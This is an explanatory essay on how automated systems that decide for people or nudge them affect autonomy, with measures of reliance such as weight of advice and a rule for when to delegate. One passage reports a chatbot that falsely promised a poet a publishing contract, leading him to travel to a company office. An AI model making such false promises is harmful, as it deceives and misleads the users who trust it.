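# Delegated and nudged decisions: how automated systems affect people's autonomy, and how people can take decisions back

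## What it means for a system to decide for people or to prompt them

An automated decision system is software whose score, ranking, recommendation or action replaces or informs a human decision. Universities use such systems to guide students through their degrees, hospitals to sort patients, and courts to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Some systems make the decision themselves, while others give a person information or a recommendation to act on. The difference matters for autonomy, which means governing one's choices by reasons and values one accepts as one's own. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists risks to human autonomy, alongside labour-market impacts, among the systemic risks of general-purpose AI.

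Course selection software can decide for a student or prompt her to decide. Suppose a second-year student has one gap in her timetable. In one version of her university's software, the program uses her transcript to predict her grade in every course open to her, picks statistics, and will enrol her on Friday unless she objects. In the other version, the program makes the same predictions but puts statistics at the top of a list. She can pick it or scroll down and pick medieval history, and the program doesn't enrol her in anything until she picks a course.

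The Friday enrolment is a delegated decision, meaning one that the system makes and carries out unless someone stops it. The ranked list leads to a nudged decision, meaning one that a person makes after the system has prompted, ranked, recommended or preset an option. The two versions differ in decision authority, the power to start, veto or override a given decision. An override is a human decision that departs from the system's output. The student can only veto the Friday enrolment, whereas with the list she has to start any enrolment herself. This is true even if both versions use the same prediction model and she ends up in statistics either way, as she may well do.

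It can be hard to tell whether a real product decides for people or prompts them. *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec, 2026) describes degree planners that take a student's goals and return an optimised sequence of courses. Although the student contributes to the decision, Borchers et al. judge that authority stays largely with the algorithm.

The literature has no standard pair of terms for this contrast. Some authors write of automation and advice, others of substitution and support. Borchers and colleagues ask when AI scaffolds a learner's capacity to act and when it substitutes for that capacity. The Cosmos Institute's blog essay *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* distinguishes technologies that propose options from those that replace people and execute decisions on their behalf, but cautions that these are dominant patterns and that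 one device can fit several. Balzan et al. (2026), in *Tools or crutches*, instead propose an "autonomy budget", which educators can use to think about how a system divides agency between students and algorithms. A budget allows for degrees, which engineers have worked with for much longer.

### Levels of automation, and nudges

Engineering thought on this question began with undersea work. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control remote vehicles and their mechanical arms at different degrees of automation. Divers were reaching their depth limits and nobody could yet build a fully autonomous robot, so designers had to divide the work between an operator and a computer. Engineers in this field already distinguished sharing control, where the person and computer work on the same task at the same time, from trading it, where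 the person hands the task over completely and may later take it back.

The lasting product of this work is a ten-level scale. The table groups the levels from the version that became standard after 2000 and applies them to the course software.

| Level | What the computer does | In the course software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person works unaided | The student reads the catalogue |
| 2–4 | Lists the options, narrows them to a few, or suggests one | The program ranks courses and she enrols herself |
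| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | She clicks "accept" and the program enrols her |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The program enrols her on Friday unless she objects |
| 7–9 | Acts, then informs the person always, on request, or at its own discretion | She finds statistics in her timetable, or has to ask |
| 10 | Decides and acts without reference to the person | She gets no notice and has no say |

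The line between nudged and delegated decisions falls between levels 5 and 6. If she doesn't respond, the system leaves things as they were at level 5 but enrols her at level 6.

A single scale, however, does not show which parts of a decision are automated. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and executing it. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The ranked list automates the first two stages almost entirely, the choice in part and the execution not at all, so a student who makes the final choice herself still relies on an analysis she had no part in. Parasuraman and colleagues also argued that automation changes people's work rather than merely reducing it, so they wanted designers to judge a system by its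 effects on the operator's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill. Critics have since objected that the ten levels imply that more automation always means less human control. Sheridan remarked in 2000, with some concern, that people had taken the published levels more seriously than he expected.

The other line of thought comes from behavioural economics, and Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein named it in their book *Nudge* (2008). A nudge is a feature of how a choice is set out (the "choice architecture") that predictably shifts people's behaviour without forbidding any option or much changing what the options cost. *The philosophic turn for AI agents* (Koralus, 2025) uses the standard example of an employer who enrols staff in an optional pension plan and lets them opt out. Enrolment is the default here because it is what happens if an employee makes no active choice.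 The employer could instead make non-enrolment the default, or require everyone to choose.

Behavioural economists and engineers classify defaults differently. Behavioural economists count opt-out enrolment as a nudge because every option remains available, while the engineers' scale puts it at level 6. Koralus points out that some employees stay in such a plan only because they never looked at the paperwork. It is hard to see in what sense those employees made a decision. For them, the default worked as a delegated decision, whatever the employer intended. The student's Friday enrolment has the same design. A pre-ticked box on a form that she must still submit is a nudge under both classifications, because nothing happens until she acts.

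### Three roles

So far the student has been a user, someone who works with the software on her own affairs. Many systems have no user of this kind. Instead, a professional (a teacher, doctor, judge, caseworker or manager) uses the software to decide about someone else, the person decided about. *Autonomy by Design*, a 2025 article on AI decision support, focuses on the professionals. Its examples include doctors who diagnose or prescribe and judges who rule on parole, and it distinguishes this focus from earlier research on the people whom automated decisions affect.

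The distinction matters because the same system can nudge one person and decide for another, so it makes little sense to ask whether a system nudges or decides without specifying for whom. Suppose a school's software suggests a mathematics group for each pupil. The teacher sees "foundation group" beside a girl's name, along with her marks and a button to change the entry, so the software nudges his decision. The girl sees only the class list, with no suggestion to accept or change, so the decision is made for her. She cannot tell whether her teacher considered the suggestion carefully or accepted it without thought.

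Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A teacher who can override the system but accepts every suggestion, even those that the marks in front of him contradict, has in effect turned a nudged decision into a delegated one.

A person may also be the subject of a system's decision. In *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, a chapter of their book on algorithms and autonomy, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) include systems that evaluate schoolteachers and risk-assessment tools in criminal justice among the cases that concern them. The teachers have not asked any software to assess them.

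### Chosen and imposed delegation

The student could switch on a setting that fills any gap in her timetable with whichever course best fits her bus times. On Friday, the program enrols her in statistics. This is delegation, at level 6 as before, but she set the aim and can switch the setting off. If the university switched the setting on for all students to even out class sizes, the screen might look exactly the same.

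Koralus frames the difference as a question of whose agent the system is. A health agency can confront people buying tobacco with gruesome pictures on warning labels, but Koralus doubts that anyone would buy an assistant that did the same, unless the law allowed no other kind. He concludes that many personalised nudges only make sense if somebody other than the user largely controls the system.

Imposed delegation is not necessarily wrong. People live under examination rules and tax codes that they never chose. Rubel and colleagues observe that teacher-scoring and risk-assessment tools do not obviously deceive, coerce or manipulate anyone, so the usual objections about autonomy do not apply. They base their own objection on the claim that people should be subject only to social systems they could reasonably endorse. On this view, the university owes its students a system whose aims and workings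 each student could accept from her own position, even if she would have preferred another.

Consenting to something does not always make the choice autonomous. Rubel and colleagues describe an employee whose boss lets her choose between unpaid extra hours and dismissal. She prefers to keep her job, but her choice is still not autonomous because the boss has constrained it illegitimately. A job applicant who agrees to automated screening may be in a similar position if every employer in her trade uses the same screening. Depending on others does not in itself undermine autonomy. Business partners need each other's expertise and remain self-governing, but dependence becomes a problem when one side can make arbitrary demands of the other.

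### Options, feeling free and governing oneself

Autonomy can be local, over one part of a person's life, or global, over its course as a whole, and a person can have one without the other. Rubel and colleagues illustrate this with two women. Ali runs most of her life as she pleases, but her employer keeps assigning her to projects she dislikes and ignores her requests for other work. She lacks local autonomy over her work but keeps her global autonomy. Bari lives in an isolated community with little money, and her family expects her to look after relatives, cook and obey her husband. She has a lot of freedom in how she does these things, which gives her local autonomy, but she lacks global autonomy. A student whom the software puts in statistics against her wishes resembles Ali. A student who chooses her courses freely every term, but from lists that never include a course leading out of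 her track, is closer to Bari.

Small impositions can also add up. Rubel and colleagues give the example of New York, where police officers made over 4.4 million street stops between 2004 and 2012. Most stops took a few minutes. But they were so frequent, and so often lacked a proper reason, that residents, especially Black and Hispanic residents, went about their lives at the whim of the police. People who assess automated decisions one at a time can miss this kind of loss.

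Autonomy therefore requires a range of options worth having. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, Rubel and colleagues note that a person who can only choose between eating bland food now and eating it later has a choice but no real control over her diet. Autonomy also requires more than feeling free, because people adjust their wishes to fit their circumstances. For example, an employee who is repeatedly passed over for promotion may decide that management never appealed to her. Philosophers call such wishes adaptive preferences. In education research, Borchers and colleagues warn that learners' reports of being in control may not match logs of their behaviour.

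Rubel and colleagues draw chiefly on two philosophers, John Christman and Marina Oshana, who disagree about what governing oneself requires. For Christman, a person is autonomous if she can form and act on values of her own and would not feel alienated from them after sustained reflection on how she came to hold them. Oshana thinks this leaves out power. She imagines a man who joins a monastic order that controls every part of his life, in full accord with his deepest values. He may meet Christman's standard, but Oshana denies that he is autonomous because he no longer has the power to direct his life. The same disagreement arises over whether a person still governs herself if she happily hands everything over to a software assistant and could not easily get it back.

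Rubel and colleagues don't choose between the two accounts, reasoning that both condemn most of the same wrongs. That seems right for their purposes, but Oshana's condition is easier to check for someone inspecting an actual system. An inspector can learn from the software and the university's rules whether a student can reverse an enrolment, but no record shows whether she would stand by her values after long reflection.

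### Agency without autonomy

Koralus builds his argument on the possibility that a system can make people better at getting things done but less self-governing. By agency he means roughly the capacity to act effectively, and by autonomy he means ownership of one's judgements about what is true and what to do. (Borchers and colleagues use "agency" for the question of who holds decision authority, so the two works are not about quite the same thing.) Modern life presents more choices than anyone can work through, and people who refuse all help will become ineffective, especially if they compete with others who accept it. People who accept the help may find that the priorities guiding them come less and less from themselves. Koralus considers neither agency nor autonomy sufficient without the other.

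His example is a man in a hurry who orders dinner through a delivery app. Without prompting, he would choose fish and vegetables from the nearest good restaurant, and he would choose the same after an hour's thought about diet and delivery times. Then the app shows him a banner with today's most popular dish. He feels he is missing out and orders that instead. He got his dinner quickly and every restaurant remained available, so neither his effectiveness nor his range of options suffered. But he acted on a reason that he would drop on reflection.

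Koralus draws a general test from such cases. A judgement is a person's own if it would stay stable under an appropriate range of further questions. He calls this condition "erotetic equilibrium", after the Greek for questioning. A good question from a tutor or a piece of software can change someone's mind, and the new view can still be entirely her own. Outside influence undermines her autonomy when it makes it harder for her to reach a view that would stay stable under such questions.

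Koralus makes a philosophical argument and reports no measurements of what assistants do to their users' priorities. His test also depends on the word "appropriate", and he concedes that nobody can fully settle which questions belong in the range. The test still helps somewhat with the student's case. Suppose her university's ranking favours courses that shorten the time to a degree, and she follows it and graduates early. If somebody had asked her in her second year whether she would stay an extra term to learn Arabic, and she would have said yes, then by graduating early she acted on the university's priority rather than her own.

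## Finding out who is actually deciding

A college may call its software "decision support" even if nobody there ever rejects its recommendations. To find out who decides, an inspector has to pick one decision, work out what each person could do about it, and then check what people do in practice. Borchers and colleagues' Agency Allocation Framework is a method for the first part of this work. They wrote it for researchers who study online learning, but little in it is specific to education.

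### The Agency Allocation Framework

The framework has five steps. The worked example is a learner who gets stuck on a problem in an online tutoring program. The first step is to specify the decision, which here is what the learner does next. She can ask for a hint, try again, wait for the program to step in or give up. She could also ask a teacher or open a textbook, but the program does not offer or record those options.

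The second step is to identify who takes part in the decision and what each of them has the authority to decide. The learner starts most actions, but the program controls when hints become available and how many attempts she gets. Her teacher may have limited the number of hints.

The third step is to describe the choice architecture, including defaults, recommended paths, constraints, timing and the reasons the learner can see. For example, a learner makes more of the decision herself if she has to ask for a hint than if it appears automatically after several errors and she has to refuse it when she doesn't want help.

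Fourth, researchers state what counts as evidence, what the evidence leaves out and who is accountable for the outcome. The program's logs record each hint request but not whether the learner felt able to refuse help. Frequent requests could mean that the hints work well, that she is gaming the program, or that the hints leave her too little to work out herself. The researchers have to say which explanations are plausible and how they would test them.

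The last step is to set the period over which to judge the consequences. Automatic hints may look successful over one exercise because the learner makes fewer errors, but over a year they may give her less practice at noticing when she needs help. Researchers should commit to their answers for all five steps in advance, much as psychologists do when they preregister studies.

Borchers and colleagues object to the common shortcut of treating engagement as evidence of agency. Clicks, time on task and completion rates are easy to collect, but people can use a system heavily without any authority over what it does. A learner can answer questions all evening in a program that picks every question for her, and a student who puts off an assignment may have good reasons for doing something else first. A hospital would make the same mistake if it counted how often doctors open a risk score and concluded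 that the doctors were in charge.

The framework is a proposal, and the tutoring case only illustrates it. The paper does not test whether two researchers would describe the same product the same way, and it lists such checks as future work.

### Six questions about a real system

When inspecting an existing product, it helps to ask separately what happens by default and how hard it is to disagree. Suppose a college's software estimates each first-year student's risk of dropping out. If the risk is above 60%, the software recommends a weekly support class that replaces one of the student's electives. The student's tutor receives the recommendation on Monday, and the college calls it advice.

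1. What is the single decision? "The college uses AI in student support" describes a purchase. The decision is whether this student joins the support class this term. The 60% threshold is a separate decision, and someone else probably made it.

2. Who can start, veto or override it? The inspector should list everyone involved and try out their powers on the actual screens, since manuals can be wrong. Here the software starts the process and the tutor can reject its recommendation. The student may have no power at all until the class appears in her timetable.

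3. What happens if nobody acts? The inspector can leave a test case alone and look at it again the following week. If the recommendation has lapsed, the tutor has a nudged decision to make. If the software has enrolled the student, it is a delegated decision, whatever the college calls it.

4. What does a departure cost in time, permission and blame? Accepting may take one click, while rejecting may take a form and a manager's approval. Blame is harder to see. If the tutor rejects the recommendation and the student drops out, his name is in the log. If he accepts it and she drops out anyway, few people will ask him why.

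5. Who set the options and the goal? The screen offers the support class or nothing. A lighter workload or a grant might help the student more, but the tutor can't select either. Somebody also chose to predict dropout rather than, say, how much students learn.

6. What do people actually do? The first five answers describe powers and pressures. Only records of decisions, or an experiment, can show how far the software changes what the tutor does.

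A lawyer may classify the same system differently, because the law has its own tests of who decided.

### Weight of advice

One measure for the sixth question comes from psychology. Suppose the tutor puts a student's risk of dropping out at 40%, sees the software's estimate of 80% and settles on 70%. His weight of advice is the distance he moved as a share of the distance to the advice:

(final − initial) / (advice − initial) = (70 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.75

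A score of 0 means he ignored the software, and 1 means he adopted its estimate. To calculate it, researchers need his initial judgement, the advice and his final judgement, in that order. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses this three-stage procedure, known as the judge-advisor system, for yes-or-no predictions as well. For those, researchers can measure how often people switch from their first answer to the system's, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the switch fraction.

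*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. In a regression of the final estimates, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own first estimate 0.55. For comparison, the paper cites an average weight of about 0.3 from earlier research on advice, and 0.54 for general practitioners who used AI to assess cancer risk.

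Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI's weight was 0.48 for those images and 0.41 for the rest, which supports asking how much time it takes to depart from the AI's suggestion.

Some of the change in experts' estimates in such a study may have nothing to do with the AI. People's estimates vary from day to day, and the experts never did a second round without the AI. If an expert guesses 60% on a bad day and then gives her usual 50% in the second round, she scores 1 against an AI estimate of 50% even if she ignores it.

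The formula can also give odd scores, below 0 or above 1. Some researchers cut these off at 0 and 1, while others use a bounded version that divides the distance the person moved by that distance plus the distance still left to the advice. The table gives both for the tutor, who starts at 40% and sees advice of 80%.

| Tutor's final estimate | Weight of advice | Bounded version |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.25 | 0.17 |
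| 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 1.25 | 0.83 |

In the first row, the tutor moves away from the advice, but the bounded version makes him look slightly persuaded. If his first estimate had been 80%, the original formula would have divided by zero, so weight of advice can't describe people who agreed with the system from the start.

Measured reliance on an adviser also depends on how researchers average the scores. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports two figures for how much participants relied on a company's AI when they revised a forecast. The figure is 0.65 when all rounds are pooled and 0.38 when scores are averaged within each participant first. Rounds where the advice was far from the first forecast count more in the pooled figure, and the within-participant average leaves out rounds where the two were close. The company's AI ranks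 first of three advisers on one figure and last on the other, although the pooled estimates are too imprecise to support a firm ranking.

An average can also hide differences between people. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), participants changed their first answer in only about a third to a half of cases. If ten tutors have an average weight of 0.4, each may have moved 40% of the way to the software's answer, or four may have copied it while six ignored it, in which case the college would want to talk to those four.

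A high weight is not a problem if the advice is good, and even a substantial weight on an estimate may rarely change the decision that depends on it. Some DNA tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so pathologists often need to decide whether a sample meets that threshold. In 560 estimates with AI, the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* moved across the threshold to agree with the AI only 67 times. They corrected an error in 29 of those cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38. Even so, their estimates were closer to the truth on average with the AI than without it.

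Finally, the measure requires people to commit to an estimate before they see the advice, but many real systems show the advice first. Fogliato (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two orders in radiology and found that asking for a provisional diagnosis first did not lengthen the task. A college could therefore try asking its tutors for an estimate before showing them the score. But the weight those tutors give the score might not match the weight it gets at a college where tutors see it as soon as they open the file.

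### Agreement with and without the output

The second measure compares decisions made with the system's output to decisions made without it. Suppose staff accept 950 of 1,000 recommendations. If they would have made the same decision in 800 cases without seeing the recommendation, the system changed a net 150 decisions. If they would have done so in 940 cases, it changed a net 10, even though the acceptance rate is still 95%. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) makes the general point that researchers cannot separate reliance from agreement that would have happened anyway unless they measure what people decide before seeing the output.

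An organisation can get the missing figure by hiding the output in a random sample of cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of this method at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score a defendant's risks of missing a court date and committing a new crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers had a recommendation for every case but gave it to the judge only in a random subset.

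When the judge saw the recommendation, the decision matched it in 75.5% of cases, compared with 69.9% when the judge had not seen it. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred without the tool, which brought a net 5.6 more decisions in every hundred into line with its recommendation (standard error 2.0). Comparing the number of bail orders would not have revealed this effect, because the judge required cash bail in about a quarter of cases in both groups. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate.

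*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures reliance using only the cases where the person and the system would have recommended different things. In the example with 1,000 recommendations, there are 200 such cases. If the system changed the staff's recommendation to match its own in 150 of them, and moved nobody away from its recommendation, the staff's reliance is 150 out of 200, or 75%. On the same assumption, the Wisconsin judge's reliance is about 19%.

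That assumption may be false, because the comparison gives only a net figure. The system could have moved 170 decisions towards its recommendations and 20 away from them. To find out, an organisation would need each person's own answer in each case, as in the three-stage procedure.

The comparison doesn't show whether the changes were improvements. High agreement may only mean that the system is right, since careful staff would accept 950 good recommendations out of 1,000 just as careless staff would. Guo and colleagues therefore distinguish between losses from following the system too often or too rarely and losses from following it in the wrong cases. For example, two tutors might each follow the software in 150 of their 200 disagreements with it, but only one might pick the cases where the software was right.

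In the 800 cases where staff would have agreed anyway, those who have stopped reading the files still get credit for independent agreement. This wouldn't show up in the figures until the system began to make mistakes, which is why some tests include planted errors. Long use can also distort the comparison, because staff who have worked with a system for years may have learned to decide as it does, even when they can't see its output.

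Both measures work best when the advice is a single number or recommendation. A tutor who discusses a student with a chatbot for twenty minutes receives many small pieces of advice, some in answer to his objections. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows how people adjust their trust over repeated conversations like this.

### How a nudge becomes delegation

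Suppose the college's software waits for the tutor's approval, so formally this is a nudged decision. In his first term he has 40 students, reads their files and rejects one recommendation in five. Then the college gives him 120 students, adds an "accept all" button and asks for a written reason for every rejection. By the third term he presses the button on Monday morning without reading the files. The software still needs his approval, so his formal powers haven't changed. But his approval no longer depends on anything he knows about the students, so in practice the software decides.

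A high acceptance rate alone would not prove this. The inspector would want to know whether the tutor opens the files and whether he still rejects recommendations that the files contradict. Speed is ambiguous, since an experienced tutor may need only a few seconds to recognise a clear case. The argument is much stronger if rejecting a recommendation is difficult or risky, the tutor's decisions match the system's far less often when the college hides its output, and he accepts recommendations whose errors he could easily have spotted.

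Many professionals resist this slide. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk scores in criminal courts and found at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Judges often overrode the recommendations, and in one study the influence of the scores fell over time. The review covers only a few tools, nearly all in the United States, and calls for more studies that follow judges over longer periods. Judges may also be better placed than most to resist, because they are used to explaining their decisions and may find it easier to override a score than a caseworker with a quota would. Their record is a good reason to measure a system's influence before concluding that it is really making the decisions, but it doesn't show what the tutor with 120 students will do.

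### Options shaped before the choice

Neither measure detects influence on which options people consider. The tutor could reject every recommendation, and so have a weight of advice of 0, but still never think of a lighter workload for anyone because the screen offers only the support class.

In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) applies this worry to decisions that shape a whole life. The word "opting" comes from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. In *Big Decisions* (2006), she argued that ordinary decision theory suits middle-sized decisions but may fail for very small and very big ones. A small decision is which of several identical boxes of corn flakes to take, where deliberation would be pointless (Oxford University Press, 2021). A big one is whether to have children. A person opts if she knowingly takes an irreversible step that will change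 her, aware of the life she is giving up. She instead converts if something overpowers her and changes her values, or drifts if she takes small steps without noticing that they commit her.

Ji argues that AI systems can make conversion and drift look like opting. A ranking or a recommended career makes one future seem realistic and sensible, while the person stops considering others. When she then applies or accepts, it looks to everyone, including her, as though she chose. This can happen even if she has many options and feels no pressure. Institutions contribute when they turn need into a predicted cost or merit into a score, because this settles what the decision is about before she arrives.

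The argument is conceptual, and its two main examples don't isolate the effect. The first is a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poetry. A chatbot praised his poems, promised him a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance and named a place to sign it, but nobody came. He printed more than 500 pages of chat records and took them by train to the company's office in Hangzhou. The chatbot's false statements are enough to explain what happened. The second is a student who chooses computer science because AI has made the subject look valuable, just as AI is changing the entry-level jobs she hopes for. Her difficulty comes from the labour market, and she could have faced it without using an AI system to choose a degree.

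Outside influence on big decisions is also not new. Ullmann-Margalit noted that institutions could use incentives to steer people towards legal aid work rather than corporate law. Ji accepts that families, teachers and markets always shape what people aspire to, but sees a special danger in how quickly AI can turn vague hopes into a fixed plan. That is plausible, but Ji doesn't compare people who planned with AI to those who planned without it. The claim that disadvantaged people face the greatest risk lacks the same comparison. As Ji points out, they may have fewer advisers to correct a bad recommendation, but for the same reason they may gain most from software that mentions a course or career nobody around them has heard of.

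A narrower version of the argument could be tested. Researchers could ask students to list the futures they are considering, give a random half access to a career adviser program, and ask everyone again a month later. It would support Ji if the students with access listed fewer futures or could no longer explain why they had dropped some, whereas listing more and comparing them better would count against the general claim. The result might well differ between programs.

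An inspector needs documents to examine decisions that have already been made. Ji wants institutions to keep lasting records of the assumptions and values behind their recommendations, and to help people return to alternatives that a failed recommendation closed off. At the college, such a record would name the person who chose the 60% threshold and explain why the screen offers a support class but no grant.

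## Choosing which decisions to hand over

Once people know who makes a decision, they still have to work out who should make it. Handing a decision to a system saves time and may prevent mistakes, but the system also makes mistakes, and somebody has to watch for them. Keeping the decision has drawbacks too, which people easily overlook because they are used to them.

### Comparing the costs

A simple rule puts both sets of costs side by side. A person should delegate a decision if

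It makes sense for a person to hand a decision to an automated system when the expected harm from her own errors, plus the time she would spend deciding, outweighs the expected harm from the system's errors, plus the effort of monitoring it and the value she places on deciding for herself. The expected harm is the error rate multiplied by the harm an error would do.

Suppose a shopkeeper orders stock every week, and each bad order costs her £200 in waste or lost sales. She gets 10% of her orders wrong, while ordering software would get 6% wrong. Placing an order takes £5 worth of her time, and monitoring the software would take £2 worth.

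- Deciding herself: 0.10 × £200 + £5 = £25
- Delegating: 0.06 × £200 + £2 = £14

Delegating saves her £11 an order, £8 from fewer errors and £3 from less time spent. She should therefore delegate unless making the decision herself is worth more than £11 an order to her.

The answer depends heavily on the error rates. If the software got 12% of orders wrong, delegating would cost £26 and she should keep the job. Leaving aside the value of deciding, she gains by delegating if the software's error rate is below 11.5%, even though at 11% it would order slightly worse than she does. She needs to know what share of her own orders would still go wrong after her checks, which may be quite different from a vendor's figure for other shops.

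Unlike the shopkeeper, a professional often doesn't bear the cost of his own mistakes. Suppose a caseworker decides benefit claims, with the same costs as the shopkeeper and a system that gets 12% of claims wrong. Delegating saves him £3 per claim, because he swaps £5 of work for £2 of monitoring, but the extra errors cost the claimants £4. The total cost of a claim rises from £25 to £26. He therefore has to count the claimants' costs as well as his own, and any satisfaction he takes in deciding should weigh little against theirs.

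### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats the shopkeeper's 10% error rate as fixed, but placing an order every week may be what keeps it that low. If she stopped and her error rate rose to 15%, deciding for herself would cost £35. The gain from delegating would then grow from £11 to £21, but only because delegating had made her worse at ordering. She would also be less able to spot the software's mistakes or take over if it failed. This loss of ability to do a task unaided after relying on a system for it is called deskilling.

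Measuring an error rate also requires a right answer. The shopkeeper knows by the end of the week whether she ordered too much milk. But a student choosing between statistics and medieval history may not yet know what she wants from her degree, and choosing courses is one of the ways she finds out. If software chooses for her, it has to work from goals she hasn't settled, and she loses a chance to work them out.

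Irreversible outcomes cause a different problem. A 6% chance of losing £200 and a 0.006% chance of losing £200,000 both have an expected cost of £12. The shopkeeper can absorb a £200 loss and order better next week, but with a £200,000 loss she would lose the shop, and with it the chance to earn the money back. The rule is most reliable for decisions that people make often and can undo.

Finally, a system may serve its provider's interests over the user's. Suppose a wholesaler supplies ordering software that favours the brands that earn the wholesaler more. If this added £12 to the cost of each order, the shopkeeper's £11 gain would be gone, though no single order would look like a mistake. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) describes a less visible version of this problem in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models carry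 values from their training and from corporate design decisions, and users who treat the answers as neutral information may adopt those values without knowing it. People have always relied on doctors and lawyers too, but they can question those professionals' advice and hold them responsible for it.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno also discuss a drawback that no individual would notice. If many people rely on the same algorithm, they may do worse as a group even though it makes each of them more accurate. For example, if all the shops in a town used the same ordering software, they could run out of the same products in the same week.

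### The value of deciding for oneself

The value of deciding for oneself is the hardest term in the rule to measure, because someone who refuses to delegate may just expect to decide better than the system, and the rule already counts that advantage through the error rates. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) introduced an experimental method for separating the practical benefits of having the right to decide from any value that right has for its own sake. The large majority of participants valued the right to decide beyond its practical benefits.

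Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, estimated how much people will pay for control. Participants chose whether to bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. The researchers separately asked them how likely they thought each was to succeed. Based on those beliefs, participants would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of decisions if they had cared only about money. They did so in 64.9%, and on average were willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to keep control.

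On a decision with expected earnings of £150, that share would be £12 to £22.50, enough to outweigh the shopkeeper's £11. But the participants were choosing whether to bet on themselves or another person in a quiz, so the same percentages may not apply to decisions about a shop's stock or to handing decisions to software.

Asking about beliefs mattered because people who overrate themselves also seem attached to control. According to the 2012 draft of *The Control Premium*, participants were 20% more likely to choose control than people who wanted only money and judged the odds accurately. Overconfidence explained some of the difference, but 34% of it could be explained only by a preference for control. A manager who says she values making her own decisions may partly be overestimating how good those decisions are.

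In *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015), Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote *Nudge*, defends people who would rather not decide. He argues that people have limited time and attention and often know that they lack information or are prone to bias, so they may want an institution they trust to pick their health insurance or pension plan. This is also a choice, and Sunstein considers it paternalistic to override it by forcing people to decide. He thinks the case for active choice depends largely on how burdensome deciding is and how much harm errors do, much as in the rule above.

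Sunstein's argument is compatible with the experiments. Most people may like control over a bet and still dread choosing a pension fund. Someone who dreads a decision may reasonably delegate it to a system that chooses slightly worse than she would, because she benefits from not having to decide. His argument is most convincing when she asked for the arrangement, understands roughly what it does and can end it.

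### How well people delegate

To use the rule, people have to judge a system's errors fairly and know how often they are wrong themselves, and they have trouble with both.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) examined the first problem in *Algorithm Aversion*. Forecasters who could choose between a human forecaster and a statistical algorithm often chose the human, although evidence-based algorithms predict more accurately. People were more reluctant to use the algorithm after seeing it work, even if they saw it beat the human, because they lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. Software that gets 6% of the shopkeeper's orders wrong makes a mistake about every 17 weeks, while she makes one about every 10 weeks. If she drops the software after its first bad order, she will go back to more frequent mistakes.

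A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can modify its forecasts. It also cites a 2003 survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting. Firms that used them made fewer forecasting errors, although they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

People distrust algorithms in some cases but not others. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between studies of trust in algorithms to the task. People rely less on algorithms for tasks they consider subjective, and they resist medical AI partly because they fear it will neglect their unique circumstances.

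Even someone with no bias against algorithms can hand over the wrong cases. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019), Fügener, Grahl and colleagues asked online workers to classify 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, with ten possible answers for each. Workers on their own got 71.7% right, and an image-recognition program got 77%. A second group could delegate any image to the program, knowing its overall accuracy but not seeing its answers. They got 74.0% right, which was not significantly better than working alone and worse than delegating everything.

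The researchers then reversed the roles, so that the program passed an image to a person if its confidence in its best answer fell below the workers' average accuracy. This combination got 87% of the images right, ten percentage points more than the program alone, and only three of the 146 workers lowered the program's accuracy. The best possible division of the images would have reached about 90%. The journal version, *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022), reports that the combination improved on the program alone only when the program delegated.

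The difference came from choosing the right cases. Based on average error rates alone, the workers should have delegated every image and accepted 77% accuracy. To do better, they had to keep the images they would get right and the program would get wrong. Among the easier images, they delegated more often as difficulty increased. But for the 41 images that fewer than 70% of people could classify correctly alone, how often they delegated was unrelated to difficulty.

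In a second experiment, 453 workers rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group chose freely which images to delegate to the program. The researchers advised a second group to delegate every image rated below 4, and the software delegated those images automatically for a third. Automatic delegation raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points over the first group, while the 1.9-point gain from advice could have been due to chance. Neither the advised group nor the automatic group did measurably better than the program alone.

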